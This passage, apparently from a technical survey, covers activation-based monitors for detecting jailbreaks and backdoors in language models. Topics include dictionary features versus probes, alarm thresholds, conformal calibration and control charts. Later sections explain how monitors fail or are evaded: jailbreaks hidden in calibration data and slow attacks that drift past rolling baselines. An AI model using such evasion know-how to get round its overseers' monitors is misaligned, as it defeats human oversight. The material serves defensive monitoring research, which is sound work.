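Rahman's result agrees with two studies from 2025. In one, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found that dictionaries did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differ from the training examples. One might have hoped for the opposite, since a feature for a general concept could transfer better than a direction fitted to particular examples. The team described linear probes as very effective and needing little compute. Partly because of this result, it gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

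*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a broader comparison on many classification tasks. Dictionary probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but the researchers could not find a way to combine them with ordinary methods that consistently beat a combination of ordinary methods alone. A plain-language summary of the study reports that dictionaries also did not help with scarce data or very noisy labels, where a ready-made set of concepts should be most useful. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers call these results "substantially more negative" than those they posted a few months earlier.

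Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), however, report in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that dictionary features outperformed both hidden states and word counts on safety classification, with a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged equally over classes) above 0.8. They compared several layers, dictionary widths and ways of pooling features over tokens. Differences in these choices and in the strength of the baselines could explain why the studies disagree. Kantamneni and colleagues found that several apparent advantages of dictionaries, such as spotting spurious correlations, disappeared once they tried simple alternatives.

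A dictionary can separate concepts well and still detect worse than the raw activations. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* compares single features with single neurons in two models and finds that the features distinguish concepts more clearly. But a linear probe can combine thousands of neurons, so it can work even when no single neuron distinguishes a concept clearly.

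All these tests also use labelled examples for both methods, but the reason to use an anomaly detector is that it doesn't need any. A dictionary that loses to a supervised probe could still help find threats that nobody has labelled. The near tie with the Mahalanobis distance is the relevant evidence on that question.

### How much does a good reconstruction prove?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether dictionaries that reconstruct well have found the right features. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. All four types of dictionary they trained explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

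Rare features that a dictionary fails to learn can cause false alarms. In the artificial data, every feature is normal, yet the dictionary has no counterpart for most of the rare ones. If real dictionaries also miss rare features, an ordinary prompt about an obscure subject and a new kind of attack could both raise the error because the dictionary lacks the features they activate.

The researchers then trained dictionaries on a real model, Gemma 2 2B. An ordinary JumpReLU dictionary explained 85% of the variance. One whose feature directions stayed at their random starting values explained 58%, and one whose directions could move only slightly from those values explained 79%. With 73,728 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, a dictionary can apparently reconstruct much of an activation without having found the directions the model uses. It might also reconstruct much of an activation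 unlike any in its training data, which would make reconstruction error less sensitive to anomalies.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Reconstruction quality was often similar for the trained and random models, but it was usually much worse when the researchers replaced the input with random noise. A dictionary's average error may therefore depend more on regularities in the text than on what the model does with it. That would make it harder to detect unusual processing of ordinary text, though similar averages don't prove that the error rises on the same inputs in trained and random models.

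Scores that use the whole dictionary, however, seem to be repeatable, as the energy score was across random starts. Suresh and colleagues argue that the individual features vary but together span much the same space. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of how often features reappear after retraining, makes the same distinction in its title. Features can vary while scores stay stable because two different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations equally well. But a repeatable score can still be inaccurate. For example, if every dictionary lacks a feature for Welsh, they will all wrongly flag Welsh text as anomalous.

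The random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues would make a useful control for detection experiments. If a random dictionary's error flagged jailbreaks as well as a trained dictionary's error did, the learned features would be adding nothing to detection.

### Computing cost

Korznikov and colleagues trained each dictionary on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. At that rate, dictionaries for all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B would take about 384 hours. This is little compute compared with training the model, but running the dictionaries can take more. The table gives rough counts for a single layer of Llama 3 8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries.

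| Detector | Multiplications per token | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Error after 500 principal components | 2 million | 2 million |
| Mahalanobis distance | 17 million | 17 million |
| Dictionary with 131,072 features | 540 million | 1.1 billion |

Running the model takes about 8 billion multiplications per token. One dictionary adds about 7%, but dictionaries at every layer would together take more than twice as much computation as the model. A monitor that scores only the last token of each prompt avoids nearly all of the added computation, though it still has to keep the dictionaries in memory.

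Checking only the text of the prompt can take even less compute, but it misses many attacks. Suresh and colleagues ran Llama Prompt Guard 2, a prompt classifier, on their jailbreak collection, and it flagged only 48.3% of the jailbreaks.

### Detecting with activations and explaining with features

Dictionaries have a clearer advantage after a detector flags a prompt, because a raw probe or a Mahalanobis distance gives a score without showing what was unusual. Rahman proposes a two-stage system called InterpGuard. A linear probe on raw activations first checks every prompt, and it reached an AUROC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets held out from training. The system runs the dictionary only on prompts the probe flags, then lists the most active features and looks up their descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. For 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the top ten features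 had a description related to safety.

An analyst deciding whether an alarm is real would also need to know how often such features appear on harmless prompts that the probe flags by mistake. A chemistry teacher's question about explosives might activate the same features as a bomb-maker's. The features may also describe the prompt without showing why the probe flagged it, since the probe may rely on directions that the dictionary discards, as Rahman's own diagnosis suggests.

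Features can also be too broad to explain much. *ConceptGuard* (2025) describes a dictionary trained on a model's first layer to find features for different kinds of jailbreak. Of the dictionary's 134 meaningful features, 131 responded strongly to prompts about illegal and dangerous activities, so one of them firing would hardly narrow down the threat. Even a precise description doesn't show that the model uses the concept. In the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, descriptions of features from nearly random dictionaries predicted with 88% accuracy where those features would fire, compared with 90% for ordinary dictionaries.

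Detailed feature descriptions are also expensive to produce. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the cost prohibitively high and notes that safety concepts are rare in the data. A two-stage system would reduce the work, because developers could describe a feature only when it first appears in an alarm.

Some researchers doubt that a dictionary is necessary even for explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in modern models are understandable on their own and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. If this is right, an analyst could explain an alarm by looking at the model's own neurons.

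Dictionaries may also help after detection by changing the model's behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses public dictionaries to adjust a model's activations during a jailbreak and reports better results than alternative methods, even on attacks that rewrite the harmful request. As with the fine-tuning by Suresh and colleagues, a feature can help correct a behaviour even if it is not the best way to detect that behaviour.

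### Translating activations into text

Newer tools explain an activation without a fixed list of features. For example, the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe activations in words. Their training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and could reveal things like a user's occupation when the model had inferred it from context. These autoencoders are too slow to check every token, because writing a 100-word description takes more than 100 steps of a model as large as the one being monitored.

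The descriptions are also hard to verify. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) instead trained a language model to write texts meant to strongly activate a given direction in the residual stream. An analyst can check a text by running it through the monitored model and measuring the activation. For Qwen3.6 27B, the tool found texts that activated 89% of dictionary features it had not seen in training. It also identified the behaviors that fine-tuned backdoors cause more often than a search through existing text did.

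Feng's tool could help an analyst trace a high reconstruction error, which has no feature to look up. The error vector is a direction in the residual stream, so the analyst could try using the tool to generate text that produces it. Feng did not test this use, and an error that mixes several missing features might not produce a clear example.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic uses to read concepts from a model's intermediate layers, takes less compute. A Jacobian is a matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages many Jacobians into one matrix per layer, so reading an activation takes a single matrix multiplication. In October 2026, Anthropic described a version that groups similar activations, fits a matrix to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. This version was better than the original at finding the intermediate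 steps in a model's reasoning.

Interpretability teams have been shifting towards work that developers can use now. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. Goodfire trained the Llama dictionary that Suresh and colleagues used. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), it reported real-time activation probes for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to score well on a task. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from mainly trying to understand a model's mechanisms completely to doing research that could help safety work immediately or within 18 months. The Anthropic team considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

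## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss nearly every attack when its threshold is set to keep false alarms acceptable to an operator. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, on four chat models and twelve families of jailbreak. One of them, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. On Llama 2 7B, its AUROC was 0.942 for a family of attacks that append an adversarial suffix. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts from real users, it caught 11% of those attacks. On Llama 3 8B, the AUROC was 0.918 and it caught 0.2%.

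This can happen when all the attacks get similar scores. Suppose every attack scores 10, and 6% of ordinary prompts score higher. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary prompts catches no attacks, while one that flags 7% catches all of them. The suffix attacks on Llama 2 came close to this. As the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, the share of attacks caught rose from 11% to 100%.

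Detectors caught less at stricter thresholds. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, the best internal detector, a supervised probe, caught 42% on average across the twelve families. MTK, which had the highest average AUROC in the study (0.962 on Llama 3), caught 17%.

### When attacks are rare

Even a 1% false-positive rate may be far too high. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches half of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises 50 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 200 is real. Even if it caught all 100 attacks, only about one alarm in 100 would be real. Reducing the false-positive rate helps much more, as the table shows for a detector assumed to keep catching half of the attacks.

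| False-positive rate | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 9,999 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Ten thousand alarms a day is about seven a minute. Process plants have faced similar rates. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021), a review, describes an explosion at a Texaco refinery where 275 alarms were active in the last 11 minutes, 87% of them classed as high priority. It cites an engineering association's advice that only 5% of alarms should be. A paper on paper mills, *Optimization paper production through digitalization by developing an assistance system* (2022), reports that sometimes half of all alarms mean nothing to the operator, and that floods of alarms can cause stress or inattention.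 Neither source measures how many real faults operators miss as a result. But in the first row of the table, 99.5% of alarms are false, and a reviewer who has dismissed 199 alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one too.

### Standard deviations above the mean

The simplest way to set a limit is to score some ordinary inputs and add a multiple of their standard deviation to their mean:

limit = mean + k × standard deviation

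Suresh and colleagues tried six values of k for their energy score, using the small model trained on clean stories. The anomalies were stories with typing errors in 80% of words. The third column below gives the share of ordinary inputs whose scores would exceed the limit if the scores were Gaussian.

| k | Ordinary stories flagged | Expected if Gaussian | Misspelt stories caught |
|---|---|---|---|
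| 0.5 | 29.7% | 30.9% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 14.8% | 15.9% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 99.8% |
| 2.5 | 0.9% | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 88.6% |

A threshold of two standard deviations gave the highest accuracy when the two groups were weighted equally, which treats misspelt stories as half of all inputs. If only 100 in a million inputs were misspelt stories, that threshold would catch all 100 but raise about 23,000 false alarms. Most operators would prefer a threshold of three standard deviations, which would catch 89 and raise about 2,000 false alarms.

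The best threshold also depends on the anomaly, as Suresh and colleagues point out. They do not give detection rates for stories with errors in only 20% of words, but we can estimate them from the AUROC of 0.815 if we assume that clean and misspelt stories both have Gaussian scores with the same spread. A threshold two standard deviations above the clean mean would then catch about 23% of the misspelt stories, and a threshold at three would catch about 4%. An operator who expected subtle anomalies might therefore choose a threshold near one standard deviation, which would catch about 61% but flag 16% of ordinary stories. A developer with no anomalies to test can only choose a tolerable false-positive rate and accept the resulting detection rate.

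The Gaussian rule worked well here because the ordinary inputs were all simple stories of the same kind. Scores on mixed traffic are likely to have heavy tails, with extreme values much more common than in a Gaussian distribution. For example, 1.8% of values from an exponential distribution lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, about 14 times the Gaussian share. For a distribution of unknown shape, the share can be as high as 10%.

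*SpecGuard* (2026) reports false positives from a backdoor detector that measures how often a small draft model correctly predicts the main model's output. They came mainly from a heavy tail of clean requests that the draft model predicted badly. Most of these requests had short replies, so separate thresholds for short and long replies might help.

Heavy tails can also cause misses, because a few extreme scores inflate the standard deviation. Suppose 1,000 ordinary scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, which puts the limit at 120 for k = 3. Adding five harmless prompts that each score 1,060 moves the limit to about 284. The detector would then miss anomalies that score between 120 and 284.

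### Quantiles and conformal p-values

An operator can set the threshold at a quantile of the calibration scores, which avoids assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. For a target false-alarm rate of 5% and 200 calibration prompts, the operator sets the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, so that ten of the 200 scores exceed it.

A conformal p-value is a slightly more careful version of the same idea. For a new input with score s and n calibration inputs,

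p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

and the operator raises an alarm if p is no larger than the target false-positive rate. Suppose nine calibration inputs score 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12. A new input that scores 9 has one calibration score above it, so its p-value is 2/10, or 0.2. An input that scores 15 has a p-value of 0.1, and so does one that scores 15,000.

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that a new ordinary input is as likely as any calibration input to occupy any given place in the ranking. If this holds, an ordinary input has at most a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 0.01 or less, whatever the distribution. The probability that an input is harmless also depends on how common attacks are, so the p-value alone does not give it.

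With 200 calibration examples, the smallest p-value the formula can give is 1/201, or about 0.5%, so an alarm that requires p ≤ 0.1% would never go off. That alarm would need at least 999 examples, and the 0.005% rate in the last row of the base-rate table would need at least 19,999. An operator could set a threshold above the highest of the 200 scores, but the data would not show how often ordinary inputs exceed it. If a detector raises no alarms on 200 fresh prompts, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%.

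Some studies use even less data. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets a 5% false-alarm limit for its detector using 50 clean prompts and checks it on 50 others, so each false alarm in the check changes the measured rate by two percentage points.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) also emphasises that the conformal guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. A company has only one calibration set, so its true false-positive rate may be higher than the target. With 200 examples and a 1% target, there is about a 40% chance that the true rate exceeds 1%, and a 9% chance that it exceeds 2%. The paper derives stricter p-values that hold for the company's own calibration set with a chosen probability, such as 95%, though these can miss more anomalies. For a single 1% target, the simplest version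 of this approach is to set the alarm threshold at the highest calibration score. With 299 examples, this gives 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate is at most 1%.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, measured how the number of calibration examples affects the false-positive rate of a classifier for malicious email. With a 1% target, the rate averaged 0.6% regardless of the number of examples, but its standard deviation across calibration sets fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 examples to 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000.

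When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the emails, a threshold tuned on a separate validation set flagged 4.0% of legitimate ones, four times the target, while the conformal limit flagged 0.8%. The conformal limit also caught fewer malicious emails, 87.5% compared with 93.8%. The difference was so large because the model gave only 11 distinct scores, which left few places to set a limit. On a classifier with more than 1,000 distinct scores, the two methods gave similar results. Using conformal p-values gives a more cautious limit but can't improve the scores.

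Tied scores would also be a problem for the unseen-feature count. Suppose 3% of ordinary prompts have exactly one unseen feature and 0.4% have two or more. An operator who wants a false-alarm rate of at most 1% has to set the threshold at two, which misses every anomaly with a single unseen feature. Squared error takes many more values, so ties should matter little.

Attacks hidden in the calibration data make the alarm threshold too high. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that such outliers often push the false-positive rate well below its target and reduce detection. If 2% of the calibration prompts are unnoticed jailbreaks with the highest scores, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate falls in the middle of the jailbreaks' scores. The detector would then miss about half of similar jailbreaks while raising almost no false alarms,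 and the operator might mistake the lack of alarms for good performance.

### Calibrating on the right people

A large calibration set doesn't help if it contains the wrong kind of text. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. MTK flagged between 12% and 27% of these, depending on the model. On a second collection of real conversations, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% for 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Equally small samples of real users' prompts gave lower rates, so the small sample size was not the cause.

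Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought MTK's false-alarm rate back to between 3% and 5%, but on Llama 2, average detection over the twelve families fell from 97% to 57%. The drop shows how much the earlier detection rates had depended on extra false alarms. Any threshold will become outdated as traffic changes, but the original ones, like the fingerprint detector's, were wrong from the start.

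False alarms also fall unevenly on users. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of security monitoring, notes that false positives in production are rarely random and come from legitimate work that resembles an attack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Google DeepMind's tests of activation probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. A service could therefore meet its overall false-alarm target and still interrupt security professionals almost ten times as often as everyone else.

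### Checking every token

An alarm that any single token can trigger will flag many long texts even at a low false-positive rate. At 0.1% per token, and with independent tokens, the share of ordinary 1,000-token texts flagged is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

To flag only 1% of such texts, the rate per token would have to be about 0.001%.

In practice, false alarms tend to come in runs, which concentrates the same number of flagged tokens in fewer texts. If each run lasts ten tokens, a 1,000-token text still has one flagged token on average but only 0.1 runs, and the share of texts flagged falls to about 10%. If all the tokens in a text were flagged or passed together, the share would be 0.1%. Calibrating on whole texts accounts for this correlation without having to estimate it.

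*SweepSketch* (2026) describes a detector for computer networks that raised 1,164 raw alarms during eight hours of harmless traffic across 5,712 address blocks. All the alarms came from a single block, and grouping repeated alarms reduced them to ten episodes.

The effect of prompt length can be extreme. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on ordinary coding requests padded with code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares three ways of combining token scores.

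| How the probe combines tokens | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Very long ordinary prompts flagged | Very long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest-scoring token for each of 20 learned scores | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Highest average over any 10 neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The mean score almost completely dilutes a short attack, while scoring by the highest tokens triggers alarms on most harmless text. The short window avoids both problems, perhaps because long texts often contain one odd token but rarely ten in a row. Text length doesn't fully explain the false alarms, though, since another probe that used the highest-scoring tokens flagged only 7.8% of the long ordinary prompts.

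Similarly, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) averages its probe's output over 16 tokens in training and uses a running average in deployment, so that a single spurious token cannot cause a whole conversation to be flagged. Chen and colleagues, in their study of bridges, also advise against checking every reading individually, because doing so greatly increases the risk of false alarms.

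An operator might also combine the p-values of many requests, for instance to check whether an account is running a campaign of attacks. Standard ways of combining p-values assume they are independent, but p-values computed from one calibration set are dependent because they share that set's sampling error. Bates and colleagues show that a common method with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has a true rate of about 20% when the batch of requests is three times the size of a large calibration set.

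### Average run length

In process monitoring, the average run length is the expected number of readings between false alarms. For independent readings, it is one divided by the false-positive rate, so a rate of 1% gives a run length of 100. At a million requests a day, that is a false alarm about every nine seconds. Limiting false alarms to one a day would require a run length of a million.

Requiring several high readings in a row can reduce false alarms, but the benefit depends on whether the readings are independent. If 1% of ordinary readings exceed the limit independently, three in a row occur about once in a million readings. If the overall share is still 1% but each high reading has a 50% chance of being followed by another, three in a row occur about once in 800 readings. The three-sample rule that Vyas and Mercangöz use for their chemical plant is therefore much weaker on correlated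 data than the independent calculation suggests, and an operator should measure the run length on long stretches of real traffic.

A longer run length usually means slower detection. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes an alarm as the first time a running statistic crosses a limit, where the limit is chosen to control false alarms under normal conditions and the statistic to keep the delay short. Xie also doubts that exchangeability holds for deployed models, because users adapt their prompts to earlier replies. A user who rewrites a blocked but harmless request five times produces five related alarms, but the conformal guarantee depends on each request being a fresh draw.

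Engineers also prevent one fault from raising the same alarm repeatedly. In the simulated plant of Vyas and Mercangöz, an alarm starts when a reading reaches a limit L but stops only when the reading falls below L − h. With L = 10 and h = 2, the readings 10.1, 9.8, 10.2 and 9.7 raise one alarm. They would raise two if the alarm stopped whenever the reading fell below 10. A monitor that scores a reply token by token could use the same rule.

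### Weighing misses against false alarms

Lowering the alarm threshold is worthwhile if the extra anomalies it catches matter more than the extra false alarms. For the energy score, with 100 anomalies in a million inputs, lowering the threshold from three standard deviations to two catches about 11 more anomalies and raises about 21,000 more false alarms, or nearly 1,900 for each extra anomaly caught. The lower threshold makes sense only if missing an anomaly is more than 1,900 times as bad as a false alarm. That might be true for a request about biological weapons, but it probably isn't for a rude joke.

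Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates, in which the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts has ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because the weights apply to rates and ordinary prompts are far more common than attacks, a single missed attack still counts for more than a single false alarm. With 100 attacks in a million requests, one missed attack would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

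The harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. Bista and colleagues propose four responses to an email based on the p-value: let it through above 0.10, send it to an analyst between 0.01 and 0.10, send it to a specialist between 0.005 and 0.01, and block it automatically but reversibly at 0.005 or below. At a million requests a day, the analysts alone could receive about 90,000 harmless cases, so a large chatbot service would need much stricter limits. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a particle detector whose alarms are graded by urgency instead. Critical alarms notify staff at any hour, while the rest wait for business hours.

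### A cheap check followed by a costlier one

Developers can set a loose first threshold if the first alarm only triggers a second check. In the base-rate example, the first stage flags 50 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. If the second check catches 90% of those attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests, it leaves 45 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so almost a third of the final alarms are real. This assumes the second check is as accurate on the flagged requests as on others. The improvement will be smaller if both stages tend to flag the same harmless requests.

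Anthropic tested such a system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that a linear probe on the model's activations sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and that the combined score would have caused 0.05% of queries to be refused. Some of those queries may have been real attacks, so the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%. An earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations. Despite the newer system's low refusal rate, testers found only one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

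The probe and the classifier also made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did, which may explain why they work well together.

Google DeepMind's version uses two thresholds. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a language model decides the cases in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google has deployed, but their false-positive rates come from test sets, not live traffic.

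Both companies trained their probes on labelled examples of harmful requests, so a one-class score based on a dictionary would probably have a much higher false-positive rate at the same detection rate. It could still serve as a first stage for threats that nobody has labelled, but the second check would have to recognise those threats. A text classifier can confirm a jailbreak, but it would dismiss the alarm if a software engineer's biography triggered a backdoor, because the text itself looks harmless.

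## What happens when the traffic or the model changes?

If the average reconstruction error on a service's traffic rises by 10% in a week, the service may have gained users in Brazil, the developer may have updated the model, or someone may have begun a jailbreak campaign. All three can look the same on a chart, but they need different responses. The operator should add Portuguese to the calibration data if the new users caused the rise, and reset the detector's limits if the model update did. If the cause is a jailbreak campaign, adjusting the limits to fit the new traffic would hide the attack.

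An operator can detect a model update by scoring the same few hundred trusted prompts every day. Apart from small numerical differences, the scores should stay the same unless the model or the software running it has changed.

| Cause | Scores on fixed prompts | Scores on live traffic | Where the rise appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| New language, product or file type | Unchanged | Higher | In the new kind of traffic |
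| Model update | Changed | Changed | Probably in most kinds of traffic |
| Attack campaign | Unchanged | Higher | Often in a few accounts or in similar prompts |

In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for digital twins, which are simulations kept in step with a real machine. They separate changes in a system's inputs from changes in how its outputs depend on those inputs. For a language-model monitor, the prompts are the inputs and the activations are the outputs. Fixed prompts reveal the second kind of change, but new harmless traffic and an attack campaign are both changes in the inputs. Someone has to read a sample of the prompts to tell those two apart. The last column of the table is only a rough guide, because a new business customer, like an attacker, may send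 thousands of similar prompts from one account.

### Charts that accumulate evidence

A limit on single readings is slow to detect a small, lasting rise. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is more sensitive because it combines each new score with the earlier ones:

E_t = r · s_t + (1 − r) · E_{t−1}

Here s_t is the latest score, r is a weight between 0 and 1, and E_0 is the reference average. With r = 0.1, the latest score counts for 10%, the one before it for 9%, and the one before that for 8.1%.

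Averaging also reduces noise. If ordinary scores are independent with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the EWMA settles at σ√(r/(2 − r)), which is 0.229σ for r = 0.1. A limit three of these standard deviations above the reference average is therefore only 0.688σ above it.

If the scores rise by 1σ and stay there, the expected rise in the EWMA after n readings is (1 − 0.9ⁿ)σ. This is 0.686σ after 11 readings and 0.718σ after 12, so the expected value crosses the limit at the 12th reading, though noise will make individual charts cross earlier or later. With a 3σ limit on single readings and Gaussian scores, each shifted reading has only a 2.3% chance of raising an alarm, so detection takes about 44 readings on average.

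The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up how far the scores exceed the reference average μ:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + (s_t − μ)/σ − k)

The running sum C_t starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit h. Subtracting the allowance k from every reading keeps the sum near zero on ordinary data. With k = 0.5, four readings of 1.2, 0.4, 1.6 and 0.8 standard deviations above average, none of which would be notable alone, give sums of 0.7, 0.6, 1.7 and 2.0.

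A CUSUM chart with the common settings k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes about 10 readings on average to detect a lasting rise of 1σ, much sooner than the single-reading limit. It also raises fewer false alarms on independent Gaussian scores, about one in 930 readings compared with one in 741.

Forcina and colleagues report an example from a diesel engine's exhaust treatment, in which the air/fuel ratio fell too low. Their chart, which accumulates evidence much like an EWMA with a weight of 0.05, raised an alarm at the 10th of 20 faulty readings. In an older chart that evaluates each reading separately, T² crossed its limit at only one isolated reading, and SPE, the counterpart of reconstruction error, never crossed its limit.

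The two charts also monitor different things, so accumulation may not explain the whole difference. The newer one tracks how the air/fuel signal depends on five engine measurements, while the older one tracks errors in predicting the signal. The normal readings were partly artificial, because the researchers replaced the faulty stretch of each real signal with values from a fitted model. In their simulations, where all the charts had the same false-alarm rate, the accumulating chart beat the older one on every type of shift. Its advantage was greater for small and moderate shifts than for large ones, which a single reading can reveal.

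### Rare inputs and large campaigns

These charts are poor at catching a single rare input. If a backdoor trigger produces one score 5σ above average, a 3σ limit on individual scores catches it. But that score raises the EWMA by only 0.5σ and adds only 4.5 to the CUSUM, so neither chart raises an alarm if it was at its ordinary level beforehand. An operator who wants to catch isolated triggers still needs a threshold on each request's score.

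Charts of individual requests would also raise too many false alarms. At a million requests a day, one false alarm per 930 readings is more than 1,000 a day. Charting the average score of a large batch makes more sense. Suppose jailbreaks make up 1% of requests and score 3σ higher than the rest. They raise the average by 0.03σ. The average of 10,000 independent requests has a standard deviation of 0.01σ, so the jailbreaks shift the chart by three of its standard deviations.

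If only 100 of a million requests are jailbreaks, the same calculation gives a shift of 0.03 standard deviations, which ordinary variation would easily hide. Real batches also vary more than batches of independent requests would, because people ask about different things at night, at weekends and during exams, so an operator should measure the chart's spread on real batches.

### When the baseline moves

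A fixed baseline eventually becomes outdated. Recalibration replaces the reference average, spread and threshold with values from more recent data, occasionally or continuously. This prevents false alarms from harmless changes, but an anomaly in the recent data can become part of the new baseline, causing the detector to miss it.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrates both effects with five simulated agents, each a language model with its own store of questions and answers. The agents learned by questioning one another. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time, so even honest agents had to change their responses. The paper summarizes the differences between the agents' responses over time as one number per step for the whole group.

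Limits fixed using steps 100 to 300 caused repeated false alarms during ordinary learning. Recalculating the limits from the previous 200 steps mostly avoided this. The researchers then made one agent reply with a planted phrase up to 75% of the time. The moving limits clearly detected the change when the agent reached that rate within 10 steps. When it took 800 steps, the limits shifted with the agent's behavior and largely failed to detect the change, even though the honest agents' accuracy fell and stayed lower.

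A lasting shift is detectable only while the window still contains readings from before it. With a window of 200, all the readings in the window come from after a sudden shift once 200 readings have passed, and the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. Helm and colleagues show that a CUSUM with a moving reference has the same weakness. A CUSUM with a fixed reference keeps accumulating evidence of the shift, but it also accumulates harmless drift.

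An attacker can exploit a rolling baseline by raising the error slowly. Suppose ordinary batches have an average error of 60 with a standard deviation of 20, and the attacker raises the average by 0.1 per batch. A baseline averaged over the last 200 batches lags about 100 batches behind, so new batches average about 10 points above it, far below a limit of three standard deviations, or 60 points. After 2,000 batches, the average error has risen from 60 to 260.

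Helm and colleagues prove that sufficiently slow attacks can evade moving limits, and they conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate every legitimate change and catch every attacker. In the proof, they assume that ordinary readings are independent. This was not true even in their simulation, but they say the result extends to some kinds of dependent data.

### Do any of these methods use activations?

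Helm and colleagues chart only the agents' responses. They suggest that internal activations might reveal hostile drift earlier, but expect the same trade-off. Xie also argues for monitoring deployed language models with sequential alarms, but would chart records of prompts, responses and feedback. Xie treats internal representations as an optional addition because they are specific to each model and operators may not have access to them.

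One related method does use activations, but it monitors a model during fine-tuning rather than live traffic. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) looks for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more broadly. The researchers run the same 115 neutral prompts through each saved version of the model and track how the average activation moves along seven trait directions. For comparison, they also use a frozen dictionary with 256 features, trained only on the original model's activations:

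drift = (z_k − z_0) / ‖h_0‖
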